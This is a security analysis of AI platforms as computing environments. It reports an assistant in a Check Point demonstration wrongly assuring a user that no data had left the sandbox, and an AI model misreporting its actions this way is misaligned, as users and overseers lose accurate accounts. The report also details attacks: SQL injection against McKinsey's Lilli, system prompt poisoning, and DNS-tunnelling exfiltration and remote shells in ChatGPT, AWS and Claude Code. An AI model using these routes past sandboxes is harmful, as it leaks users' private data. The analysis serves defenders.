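# Threat modelling for AI platforms as general-purpose computing environments

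## What an AI platform is and what the security of a consumer app assumes

An AI platform is a service or program that combines an AI model with application code, tools, storage and computing infrastructure, and lets users or third parties run tasks of their own choosing. Examples include ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant inside Microsoft's office software), and coding agents such as Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine. Most of these products grew out of a text box that returned text. They now execute code, store files, call outside services, load third-party extensions and keep state between sessions. On an ordinary computer, the operating system handles most of these functions.

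Securing such a product starts with a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, where the level of trust changes, and what the designers assume will work. Software companies have long made threat models for consumer apps, and phone makers have built a good defence based on them. That defence depends on assumptions about what an app is, which few people write out because they are close enough to true for a banking app or a game.

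### The four questions of a threat model

In the banking app, the customer's money and login need protection. The attacker might be a thief holding the phone, a malicious app on it, or someone listening on a café's Wi-Fi. Trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees, lie between the app and the phone's operating system and between the phone and the bank's servers. On the fourth question, the designers assume that the operating system enforces its own rules and that the bank's servers run the bank's software. This question is easy to skip, and a wrong answer is hard to spot later because a false assumption doesn't show up as a missing part on a diagram of the system.

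Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives a narrower definition, which covers the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, describes a procedure in which engineers draw the system's boundaries, identify the assets, map how data flows, and then list possible threats and vulnerabilities. They usually draw up this list from a published framework. The chapter names several, including STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

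The chapter then works through the example of a company's AI service that users reach through a browser. The browser is in a low-trust zone, and the programming interface that receives requests is in a medium-trust zone. The database and the model sit behind the interface in a high-trust zone, where the defender can reasonably assume that the data is accurate and processes work as intended.

An engineer would draw an ordinary web service the same way. Putting the database in the high-trust zone seems fine, but putting the model there is doubtful. Rescorla gives two reasons why AI systems are unusually hard to secure. The first is the number of mutually suspicious actors: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, whoever wrote the documents that users feed it, and the outside systems it contacts. The second is that even the designers of an AI system cannot reliably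 predict its behaviour, including on inputs very close to ones it saw in training. If Rescorla is right, the high-trust zone contains a component that nobody can count on to work as intended. Putting the model in that zone also fits poorly with the chapter's own list of threats to the model, which includes prompt injection (text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions).

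### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and types a request to chart them by month and save the result.

Application code, which is conventional web software, receives the request first. It checks the login, stores the file, fetches the user's settings and earlier conversations, and passes everything to the agent runtime. The agent runtime, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, is the ordinary program around the model that builds the model's input and carries out its tool calls. It combines the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and their descriptions, any saved notes about the user, the request, and perhaps the first rows of the spreadsheet into one long input.

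The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or draw a chart itself. When the task needs a tool, the model produces text in a special structure that names the tool and supplies the arguments. Here the tool runs Python, and the argument is a short program the model has just written. The runtime detects the structure and invokes the tool, and in the basic design Rescorla describes, it does so without notifying the user.

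The program goes to a code sandbox, an isolated environment in which the platform runs code written by the model or the user. The sandbox is often a container or a small virtual machine holding a copy of the file. The program produces an image, printed output, or an error message. The runtime adds this result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating the process until the model answers without requesting a tool. The application code then saves the chart to storage and shows the answer. It may also save a note that this user likes monthly charts, which will be part of the model's input next week.

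A model that calls tools in a loop like this to reach a goal is an agent. Even this simple task crosses a trust boundary at nearly every step: from the user into the application code, from the file into the model's input, from the model's output into the runtime, from the runtime into the sandbox, and from storage into later sessions. If the sandbox has a network connection, there is another boundary between it and the internet. The file's contents enter the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, and the model's output runs as a program that no person has read, both of which a web developer would normally try to prevent.

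Some of a platform's tools run on the provider's machines and others on the user's. A tool can be as limited as a weather lookup or as broad as running any command on the user's computer with the user's own rights, which is why Rescorla finds it hard to reason about the safety of any given tool. Each tool comes with its own description, so nobody has to retrain or adapt the model to add another. Installing a tool may therefore change what the platform can do and make an existing threat model inaccurate.

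### How ChatGPT became a platform

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a chat window. It first opened ChatGPT to developers in 2023, with custom versions called GPTs and a store for them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025), companies ended up using the store mostly to build apps for internal use. OpenAI tried again in October 2025, when apps from Spotify, Zillow, Figma, Canva and Booking.com began to run inside the conversation and it announced a development kit for other developers.

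That week Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the plan for the next few years was for ChatGPT to become "more like an operating system where you can come and use applications", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Kiss goodbye to your smartphone OS*. He conceded to Axios that ChatGPT runs on something else and is not literally an operating system. The comparison was mainly commercial, presenting ChatGPT as a place where people go to find other software. Whether it holds for security depends on what the product executes, stores and connects to, which was still debatable in October 2025.

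In July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes as the company's "super app". On 29 September it launched dots, agents that keep working when nobody is typing. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and can work directly on its owner's laptop if the owner permits it. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dots' memory of past conversations and decisions, and ChatGPT Space, a shared area where several people and several agents can edit the same file at once. Outside developers can publish full applications inside ChatGPT, and users can find them through a directory.

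OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide and enabled them by default for Enterprise customers (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

Several of OpenAI's built-in safeguards closely resemble those in an operating system. When a dot has no assigned task and looks for ways to help, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only. Actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must pass a check called auto-review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. Forlini adds that dots ask the owner before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software, and that owners can add their own rules.

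A threat model needs to identify which part of the system enforces each safeguard. A read-only connection can stay read-only whatever text the model produces, provided the software behind it lacks permission to write. A rule that exists only as an instruction to the model fails whenever the model doesn't follow it.

Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, tested a dot for several days before the launch, and both he and the agent got confused about where it should be working: on its own computer, in the browser inside the app, or in a separate thread it had started. He meant this as a usability complaint, but it is also a security problem, because an owner asked to approve an action can't judge what it might reach without knowing which machine it will run on.

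### Four ideas from operating systems

Designers of shared computers faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when one machine had to run programs belonging to people who had no reason to trust one another. The analysis below relies mainly on four ideas from that period.

Process isolation means that the operating system gives each running program, or process, its own region of memory, which other processes cannot read. A process must request access to files, devices and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system.

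Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. A torch app, for example, doesn't need the contact list. This is workable on a phone because an app does a fixed set of things, so the developer can pick its permissions from a menu and an analyst can compare them with the code (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). The permissions an agent needs change from task to task.

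The trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work correctly for the security guarantees to hold. If attackers take over a word processor, the kernel still stops them from reading another user's files, but nothing stops them if they take over the kernel. Designers therefore try to keep the trusted base small and build it from parts that behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware flag that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as instructions.

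If a platform relies on its model to refuse harmful requests, the model becomes part of the trusted base, and its behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a no-execute bit that worked only some of the time. They also consider a monitor that correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attackers should do better, since they can learn from each failure and need not guess at random.

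The fourth idea comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access by a user or program to a file, device or other resource against a policy. Anderson set three criteria for it:

- It must be non-bypassable. Every access goes through the check, with no second route around it.
- It must be tamper-proof. The programs under its control cannot alter the mechanism or its policy.
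- It must be verifiable, which in practice means small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third criterion requires a mechanism simple enough for someone to reason through every case, because a round of testing that finds no holes only shows that the testers found none. A large language model is far too complex for that. Christodorescu and colleagues state that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly, so on Anderson's terms a model cannot be the reference monitor, however rarely it fails. It can still be useful as an extra layer in front of one.

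### How a phone secures an app

Android applies these ideas directly. According to Android's *Application Sandbox*, the system assigns every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, adapting an old Unix method for separating human users to separate programs. If one app tries to read another's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the kernel blocks it. Because this check happens below the app, it applies whatever language the developer used, and native machine code is confined in the same way as interpreted code. On a properly configured phone, an attacker generally has to compromise the Linux kernel to break out of the sandbox.

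Engineers have kept adding to Android's app sandbox. Version 5.0 used SELinux, a set of system-wide access rules that individual apps cannot relax, to separate the system from the apps. Version 8.0 added a filter on which kernel functions an app may call, and version 9 gave each ordinary app written for it its own SELinux sandbox. These additions are probably both good engineering and a record of where the original sandbox fell short.

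Apple puts more weight on controlling which code runs. *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* requires all executable code to be signed with a certificate that Apple issued, and Apple verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one. Outside the European Union, every iPhone app comes from the App Store and must first pass automated and human review, according to *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*. The phone checks signatures again as it loads each page of executable memory, to make sure the app hasn't changed since it was installed or last updated.

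The signature covers an app's special permissions, called entitlements, so an app cannot add new ones undetected. Most apps also cannot write new code into memory and run it. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, memory can be both writable and executable only under tight conditions, as with the Safari browser's JavaScript compiler.

The developer is responsible for the rest. The usual checklist is the Mobile Application Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Open Security Architecture's *OWASP Mobile Application Security Verification Standard v2.1* lists 24 requirements in eight groups: storage, cryptography, authentication, network communication, platform interaction, code quality, resilience and privacy. Under OWASP's *MASVS CODE*, an app must require an up-to-date version of the phone's system,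 have a way to enforce updates, and contain no components with known vulnerabilities. Other requirements, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *OWASP MASVS*, cover cleaning untrusted input, using embedded browser windows safely, and identity pinning, where the app accepts only a specific, expected identity from the developer's own servers.

These are sensible rules. They are also, nearly all of them, rules about a program that one developer wrote, finished and shipped.

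### Seven assumptions

The following list is a reconstruction of what has to be true, or nearly true, for the phone makers' and OWASP's approach to deliver what people expect from it. Neither set out the list themselves. All seven items are idealisations that real apps depart from, and web browsers and plug-ins strained several of them long before language models existed.

1. **Reviewed code, and not editable data, fixes the app's behaviour.** Apple's signature covers code. That is worth something because the code determines what the app will do, so a reviewer who has examined it has examined the behaviour. Plenty of apps already bend this by fetching settings from a server, which lets a developer switch on a feature after the review.

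2. **The app runs only its developer's code and contacts known destinations.** A ban on unsigned code enforces the first half. Identity pinning presupposes part of the second, since a developer can pin only servers that the developer can list. A browser breaks both halves on purpose: it runs whatever scripts a page contains and connects to whatever address the user or the page supplies.

3. **Content is data and cannot give orders.** A photo viewer displays a picture of a sign reading "delete everything" and deletes nothing. When content does take control of a conventional program, there is a bug, and a developer can usually find it and fix it. With agents the line is much harder to draw. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that, asked to summarise a report in a bug tracker, sees that the report depends on another and decides to summarise both. That is what the user would want,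 and it is also a case of text on a page changing what the agent does. In their account, what separates it from prompt injection is where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

4. **A system beneath the extensions keeps them apart, and each declares its permissions.** On a phone the extensions are the apps, and the kernel does the separating. The assumption already fails inside a single app. An advertising library that a developer includes runs in the app's own process and can generally use whatever permissions the app holds.

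5. **A check binds the whole process, whichever route it takes.** Android attaches the user ID to the process, so the kernel's answer should not depend on which function the app called to reach a file. This works where all the routes meet at one point, and they don't always. Until version 10, apps could go to shared photo folders directly by file path as well as through the system's media service, and Android had to close off the direct path. In many agent designs, Christodorescu and colleagues argue, there are no such layers at all between the prompt and the tools, so a policy applied at the tool call can leave gaps.

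6. **Customers upload data, not programs.** A photo service keeps millions of people's pictures on shared machines and never executes one. Cloud hosting companies sell exactly the opposite service, and they put a great deal of engineering into keeping tenants, the customers who share their infrastructure, away from each other. A consumer app's designers normally feel no need to.

7. **The program has no aims and does not look for ways around its limits.** When a phone refuses an ordinary app access to the contacts, the app shows an error or carries on without them. Malware does hunt for a way through, but along lines its author laid down. An agent with a goal may treat a refusal as one more obstacle and try something else, with no attacker anywhere in the story. Rescorla reports that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, and applies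 this to non-adversarial settings too.

The browser is the most useful precedent here, because its makers gave up the second assumption decades ago and had to replace it. Android's sandbox isolates an app as a whole, but a browser opens pages from unrelated sites inside one app. According to the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, Chrome on Android therefore adds a two-layer sandbox for its own low-privilege processes. Web standards add further protections. The same-origin policy restricts which page data a third-party script can read, a content security policy limits which scripts a page may load, and subresource integrity detects a script that has changed since the site's developer approved it.

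Christodorescu and colleagues treat new instructions that arrive in an agent's input as the equivalent of code that a web page loads while it runs. Browsers can handle such code because a script normally comes from an explicit address over an authenticated connection, and because a sandbox can confine it. The origin of an instruction in a model's input is hard to establish. Confinement is either unavailable or depends on training the model to rank some sources of instructions above others, which works only with some probability. A website's owner also chooses which outside scripts the page will include, whereas an agent's user typically describes a task loosely and wants the agent to pick up the remaining instructions along the way.

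## Application code: the breach of McKinsey's Lilli

On 9 March 2026 the security firm CodeWall disclosed that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, without a password or inside knowledge. The case tests the first of the seven assumptions, that reviewed code, not editable data, determines an app's behaviour. The standing instructions for Lilli's model were stored in a database that the agent had apparently gained the ability to edit.

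McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the firm's staff of more than 43,000 send it over 500,000 prompts a month. Much of its usefulness comes from retrieval, which McKinsey's technology chief at the time explained to the news site The Stack. The firm converts its documents into an index that software can search by meaning as well as by keyword. When a consultant asks a question, Lilli fetches the most relevant passages, ranks and filters them, and has a model write an answer that cites the source documents.

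An answer therefore depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions that set the model's role and limits), the passages in the index, and settings such as the choice of model. These are all data, so a code signature like Apple's would not detect a change to any of them.

### SQL injection and the flaw in Lilli

Web applications usually keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. Each command is a line of text, and a careless developer builds it by joining fixed wording to whatever the user typed. A bank's website might look up a balance like this, in an example adapted from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*:

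`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

The application supplies everything except `tom`, which comes from a form. Suppose a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the condition is true for every row and the database returns every customer's balance. Other inputs can change or delete records if the application's database account has permission to do so. This attack is called SQL injection because the database executes the attacker's data as an SQL instruction.

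The standard fix is the parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then looks for a customer literally called `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and now rare in websites, but he doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely.

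According to CodeWall, Lilli's developers used parameterised queries for the values in a request but inserted the field names directly into the SQL command. Requests reached the application as JSON, a format that pairs field names with values, such as `{"topic": "steel", "region": "Europe"}`. To record that search, a program might build the command `INSERT INTO searches (topic, region) VALUES (?, ?)`, with a placeholder for each value. (This example is illustrative, since CodeWall didn't publish its actual requests.) Whoever sends a request can rewrite `topic` as easily as `steel`, and placeholders can't protect the field names because they work only for values, not for the names of tables or columns. OWASP advises developers to take such names from their own code or, failing that, to accept only names on a fixed list.

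The agent started with Lilli's public developer documentation, which described over 200 endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those recorded users' searches. Error messages from the database repeated the agent's field names word for word, a sign that the names were reaching the SQL command. The agent then made fifteen attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until it got live data back. It also found that Lilli returned an individual employee's search history without checking who had requested it. CodeWall reported full access to the database within two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the job cost $20 in model usage.

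Price added that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used open-source scanner missed it too. This is believable, since security analyst Edward Kiledjian notes in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, his assessment of the public evidence, that most testing tools concentrate on values and do little to test field names.

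### How much the agent reached

CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the retrieval index. It also lists 95 configurations of system prompts and model settings across 12 types of model, which later reports usually shorten to "95 system prompts". CodeWall alerted McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day.

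McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. It added that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, accessed client data or client confidential information. McKinsey did not address CodeWall's counts, but a person close to the firm disputed one of them in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, saying that the agent had obtained 728,000 file names but that the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall claims in its post that the names led to direct download links.

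Both sides could be mostly right. Kiledjian finds that CodeWall's post conflates what an attacker could have reached, what the agent read, and what it copied out. The 46.5 million figure might be a row count, which a database can report without returning any messages. CodeWall published no screenshots, sample requests, or details about the limits of its access.

Price says McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date, which would lend the figures some support. But he also wrote in the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that a language model had produced most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. Without the agent's logs, its report of its own success is weak evidence.

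Sources also disagree about whether McKinsey had authorised the breach. Price regards the company's public disclosure policy as explicit authorisation. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) describes the policy as covering designated systems, and Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli's production database was one of them.

The argument about prompts depends on CodeWall's claim that an attacker could have rewritten them with one `UPDATE` command inside one web request. CodeWall doesn't claim to have done so. The flawed endpoint did write to the database, since its job was to record searches. Changing a different table would normally require a database that accepts a second command in the same request, and an account with permission to change that table. Developers often give application accounts such broad permissions for convenience, although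 OWASP warns against it. CodeWall is probably right, but outsiders can't verify its claim.

### What a writable prompt changes

Lilli's system prompt goes to the model with every request, so an attacker who edits it in the database changes how the assistant answers the next question from any McKinsey employee. Changing a bank balance in an ordinary app's database can also do serious damage, but it doesn't change how the program handles balances. Editing the prompt leaves the code unchanged, so there is no new release for anyone to review. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have skewed financial models, removed the assistant's refusals, or had it slip confidential details into text that consultants would then paste into clients' documents.

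*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) formally defines the attack as finding an altered system prompt *s′* such that *f*(*s′*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in some set *X* of user prompts. Here *s* is the original system prompt and *f*(*s*, *x*) is the model's response to the user prompt *x*. The model itself stays fixed. The paper treats a larger *X* as a more serious attack, but a careful attacker might prefer a small one. An instruction that applies only to questions about one company up for sale would leave every other answer normal, and few people would notice.

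Taken literally, the inequality also holds when McKinsey's own engineers improve a prompt. The text alone often won't show whether a change is an attack or an update. That depends on who made the change and whether they had the authority to make it.

The settings an ordinary app fetches from a server usually select among behaviours that a developer wrote and a reviewer could have read, whereas a prompt can request anything the model can do. The closest conventional equivalent is probably a website that stores scripts in its database, where an attacker who changes one row can run code in every visitor's browser. Web developers know that such a row is code and have tools for dealing with it, but a system prompt looks like a paragraph of English in a text column.

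There is no public report of anyone altering Lilli's prompts. In May 2025, however, someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began giving users theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company restored the earlier prompt and promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*.

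If xAI's own explanation is accurate, one edit changed a public chatbot's behaviour even though the company already had a review process for such edits. The chatbot's answers were strange enough to make the news within two days, but a slightly too favourable view of an acquisition target would not attract that kind of attention.

### An ordinary web failure or a different threat

Simon Willison, a developer who has long warned about prompt injection, was disappointed by the Lilli case and called it "a run-of-the-mill SQL injection" on Hacker News. Michael D'Angelo, co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, largely agrees about the entry point, which did not require tricking the model. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, he traces it to public documentation, missing logins, unsafe SQL and missing checks on who may see a record.

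A second break-in supports this view. Coverage of the Lilli breach prompted Rehme, Piontek and Marx to examine another large organisation's AI assistant, as they describe in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*. Its developers had left a debugging mode switched on, so a single malformed request returned an error page containing the administrator's username and password. With those, the researchers could read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration. They also found live login tokens for the organisation's Microsoft identity service, which gave access to the profiles of millions of accounts. The attack did not use SQL injection, so fixing only Lilli's particular bug would not have prevented it.

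Attackers are using conventional methods against AI infrastructure to get the passwords and free computing power that intruders want from almost any server. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders exploiting LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from different providers, and then harvesting credentials and mining cryptocurrency. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded credential theft, mining and command execution on them, along with prompt injection.

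Other commentators think the writable prompts make Lilli a different kind of case. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares them to a supply-chain compromise that affects the reasoning behind corporate decisions. STRIDE has always had a category for this risk, tampering, although Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that traditional security frameworks have none. But an engineer working through STRIDE may not recognise that a column of English text controls the program.

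D'Angelo and Kiledjian both conclude that the way in was ordinary but the consequences were specific to AI, which seems right. This affects what the investigation afterwards needs to cover. McKinsey's statement addresses whether anyone *read* client data, the usual question after a breach, but not whether anyone *changed* a prompt while the flaw was there. Wharton recommends asking whether prompts were changed after every such incident, and whether earlier answers need checking again.

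### Prompts, indexes and settings as assets

A threat model for a platform like Lilli should therefore list system prompts, retrieval indexes and model settings among the assets to protect. Their secrecy matters somewhat, since a leaked prompt helps an attacker plan, but their integrity matters more. The model should receive only text and settings that an authorised person has approved.

The index is easy to overlook because an attacker can use it without touching the prompt. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) concludes that any store of structured data that agents consult is vulnerable to attack if nobody verifies where its contents came from. In one scenario, an attacker adds a false note to a code-checking assistant's memory that its test for SQL injection raises false alarms, and the assistant then dismisses real vulnerabilities. In Lilli's case, an altered passage would have arrived with a citation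 to a genuine McKinsey document, and only a consultant who opened the original could have spotted the mismatch.

Separate storage would have done the most to contain the Lilli flaw. The endpoint that recorded searches only needed to add rows to one table, so its database account should have had no other rights. Prompts can be kept in a different store that the application can only read, or shipped with the code and reviewed the same way.

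Versioning keeps every earlier text of a prompt, so staff can see what changed and restore an earlier version, as xAI did. The runtime could also compare each prompt with a fingerprint of the approved version before using it, much as an iPhone rechecks signatures while an app runs. Change control determines who may approve an edit and records that they did. ETSI's European standard *EN 304 223* (2025) already requires developers to keep an audit trail for a system's models, datasets and prompts.

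CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because whether a change leaves a trace depends on what the organisation chose to record. The records also need to be stored where the intruder can't edit them.

These measures suit the 95 configurations that McKinsey itself controlled, but they are harder to apply to the 384,000 AI assistants that CodeWall also counted on the platform. That is almost seven for every user account, so staff presumably created most of them, each with its own instructions. McKinsey can't put all of those through a release process without defeating their purpose. It can restrict editing of an assistant's instructions to the owner and keep a history of the edits. It also has to set the assistant's access to data and tools outside those instructions, so that rewriting them doesn't grant new permissions.

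## The code sandbox: the hidden outbound channel in ChatGPT

Custom GPTs are ChatGPT's version of the assistants that McKinsey's staff built in Lilli. A custom GPT is ChatGPT with someone else's instructions, reference files and connections to outside services added, and users talk to it much as they would to the ordinary product. OpenAI enforced one important limit outside those instructions by giving the code sandbox no direct internet access. On 30 March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* showed that data could still leave the sandbox through the service that looks up internet addresses.

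The second of the seven assumptions is that an app runs only its developer's code and contacts only known destinations. ChatGPT breaks the first half by design, because its sandbox exists to run new code. Protection therefore depends entirely on the sandbox's network limits.

### The intended safeguards

As designed, ChatGPT had few obvious ways to leak data. Programs in the sandbox couldn't open connections to outside machines. Web search wouldn't put sensitive chat content in web addresses, a common way to leak data because a site's owner can read every requested address in the logs. A custom GPT could send data to an outside service through a feature called Actions, but the user first saw a dialog with the destination and the data, and could refuse.

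Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, had tested the same sandbox from the outside on 26 January. Direct requests failed. Software packages arrived through a proxy, an intermediary server, inside OpenAI's network. A download tool rejected any address that hadn't already appeared in the conversation, which stops an attacker from using planted text to create an address containing private data. One short invented query got through a separate browsing tool, but a filter blocked a longer one containing the earlier prompts. Willison concluded that the setup was probably all safe, but wondered whether it would withstand a seasoned security researcher.

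His tests covered the web routes, and on those he seems to have been right. He didn't report testing name lookups.

### How a name lookup carries data

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into those addresses. A program sends the name to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to whoever runs the local network. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries other servers until it reaches the one responsible for that domain. The domain's owner controls that last server and decides which names exist beneath the domain, so a query for anything.example.com reaches the owner's server with the full name intact.

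An attacker who owns a domain can use DNS lookups to exchange data with a program in the sandbox. The program looks up a name under that domain that begins with a piece of encoded text. The query delivers the text to the attacker's server, even if no machine of that name exists. The server's reply can carry a fragment of a command, which a program in the sandbox combines with later fragments. Security engineers call this DNS tunnelling, and it is much older than language models.

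A firewall that blocks outside connections does not stop this channel, because the sandbox contacts only its DNS resolver, which is legitimate infrastructure, and the resolver forwards the query. Check Point Research found that DNS lookups still worked in ChatGPT's sandbox as part of its normal operation.

The channel is narrow, but a textbook estimate shows how little that helps the defender. A full domain name can have about 250 characters. The attacker's own domain and some punctuation use up part of that, leaving perhaps 200. Names ignore capitals, so the 26 letters and 10 digits provide 36 distinct symbols, enough for an encoding with 32 of them, or 5 bits per character. One lookup then carries

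200 × 5 = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes,

and a 2,000-byte summary, roughly 300 words of English, needs 2,000 ÷ 125 = 16 lookups. A one-megabyte file would need 8,000, which a monitoring system has a fair chance of noticing. Sixteen would be much harder to pick out.

The victim's assistant helps to close that gap by compressing the data. A traditional intruder with a narrow channel had to copy whole documents or guess which parts mattered. Check Point Research points out that an attacker can instead have the model send its own conclusions, such as a medical assessment or the gist of a contract.

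### The "personal doctor" demonstration

In the simplest version of the attack, the victim pastes in a hostile prompt, perhaps one advertised online as a way to unlock paid features, and every later message in that chat could then leak. Hostile text can also reach a model through documents and web pages. With a custom GPT, the victim doesn't have to paste anything, because the builder can put the hostile instructions in the GPT itself. OpenAI does not give builders access to people's conversations with their GPTs, but this attack gave dishonest builders a way to get at them.

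Check Point Research built such a GPT to act as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms, and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a normal-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received both the assessment and the patient's identity. No approval dialog appeared because the data hadn't gone through Actions.

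The user then asked whether the data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not, and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

According to Check Point Research, the model assumed that the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer to refuse or one that required the user's consent. The same false assumption probably produced the denial. If so, the denial repeated the designers' belief about the sandbox and contained no information about what the sandbox had done. Only a record of network traffic, including the resolver's, could have settled the question.

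The researchers also used the channel to send commands into the sandbox. Commands arrived in the answers and results left in the questions, which gave the researchers a remote shell, a way to run commands on the sandbox's Linux system from their own machine. Those commands never passed through the model, so its safety training and checks didn't apply, and nothing appeared in the chat. The demonstration stayed inside the sandbox, and Check Point Research does not claim to have reached other users' data or OpenAI's wider systems.

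OpenAI confirmed that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than five weeks before the disclosure. This finding is therefore better supported than CodeWall's account of Lilli, where the vendor accepted that the flaw existed but not the reported scale. Check Point Research doesn't describe the fix or say how long the channel had been open or whether anyone else had used it.

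### The same gap at Amazon

AWS sells a code sandbox called AgentCore Code Interpreter to companies that build their own agents. AWS had advertised its "sandbox" network mode as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that public name lookups still worked there too, and used them to build a remote shell.

AWS took more than seven months to settle on a response. BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November. By 17 November it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors". On 23 December it decided against another fix and said it would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

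AWS said it left DNS lookups on because sandbox mode lets programs reach S3, Amazon's storage service, and they need DNS to find it. According to BeyondTrust, storage access was a key customer requirement. The product therefore needed the same lookups that created the hole, which may be why the first fix didn't last. The later fix suggests that AWS could restrict lookups without blocking storage access.

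Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, independently found the same gap and reported it on the day AWS told BeyondTrust about the rollback. Inside the sandbox, its researchers had found an undocumented web address that AWS software used to upload logs to S3. AWS confirmed that this was intentional and that the address allowed uploads to only one location. But a machine that can send logs to S3 is not fully disconnected, so the researchers asked how it found S3 and tried looking up other domain names.

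They also noticed that the word "sandbox" led customers to trust the isolation, so customers often gave these sandboxes powerful permissions that they would never have given to one with open internet access. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit made this worse. BeyondTrust reports that it could read every storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account. Because the sandboxes were less isolated than customers believed, these permissions increased the amount of data an attacker could steal.

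AWS recommended its private-network mode to customers who needed complete isolation. That mode takes more work to configure, and Gebala reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that it still leaked DNS after Unit 42's disclosure. Customers have to add a DNS firewall to stop the leak.

### Approved commands and approved servers

Claude Code had a similar problem a year earlier, without any isolated sandbox. It asked permission before running most commands, but a built-in list exempted some supposedly harmless ones. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that the list included several network diagnostic tools, which look up any name they are given. Hostile text in a source file could make the agent read a secret key and send it out in a lookup without asking the programmer.

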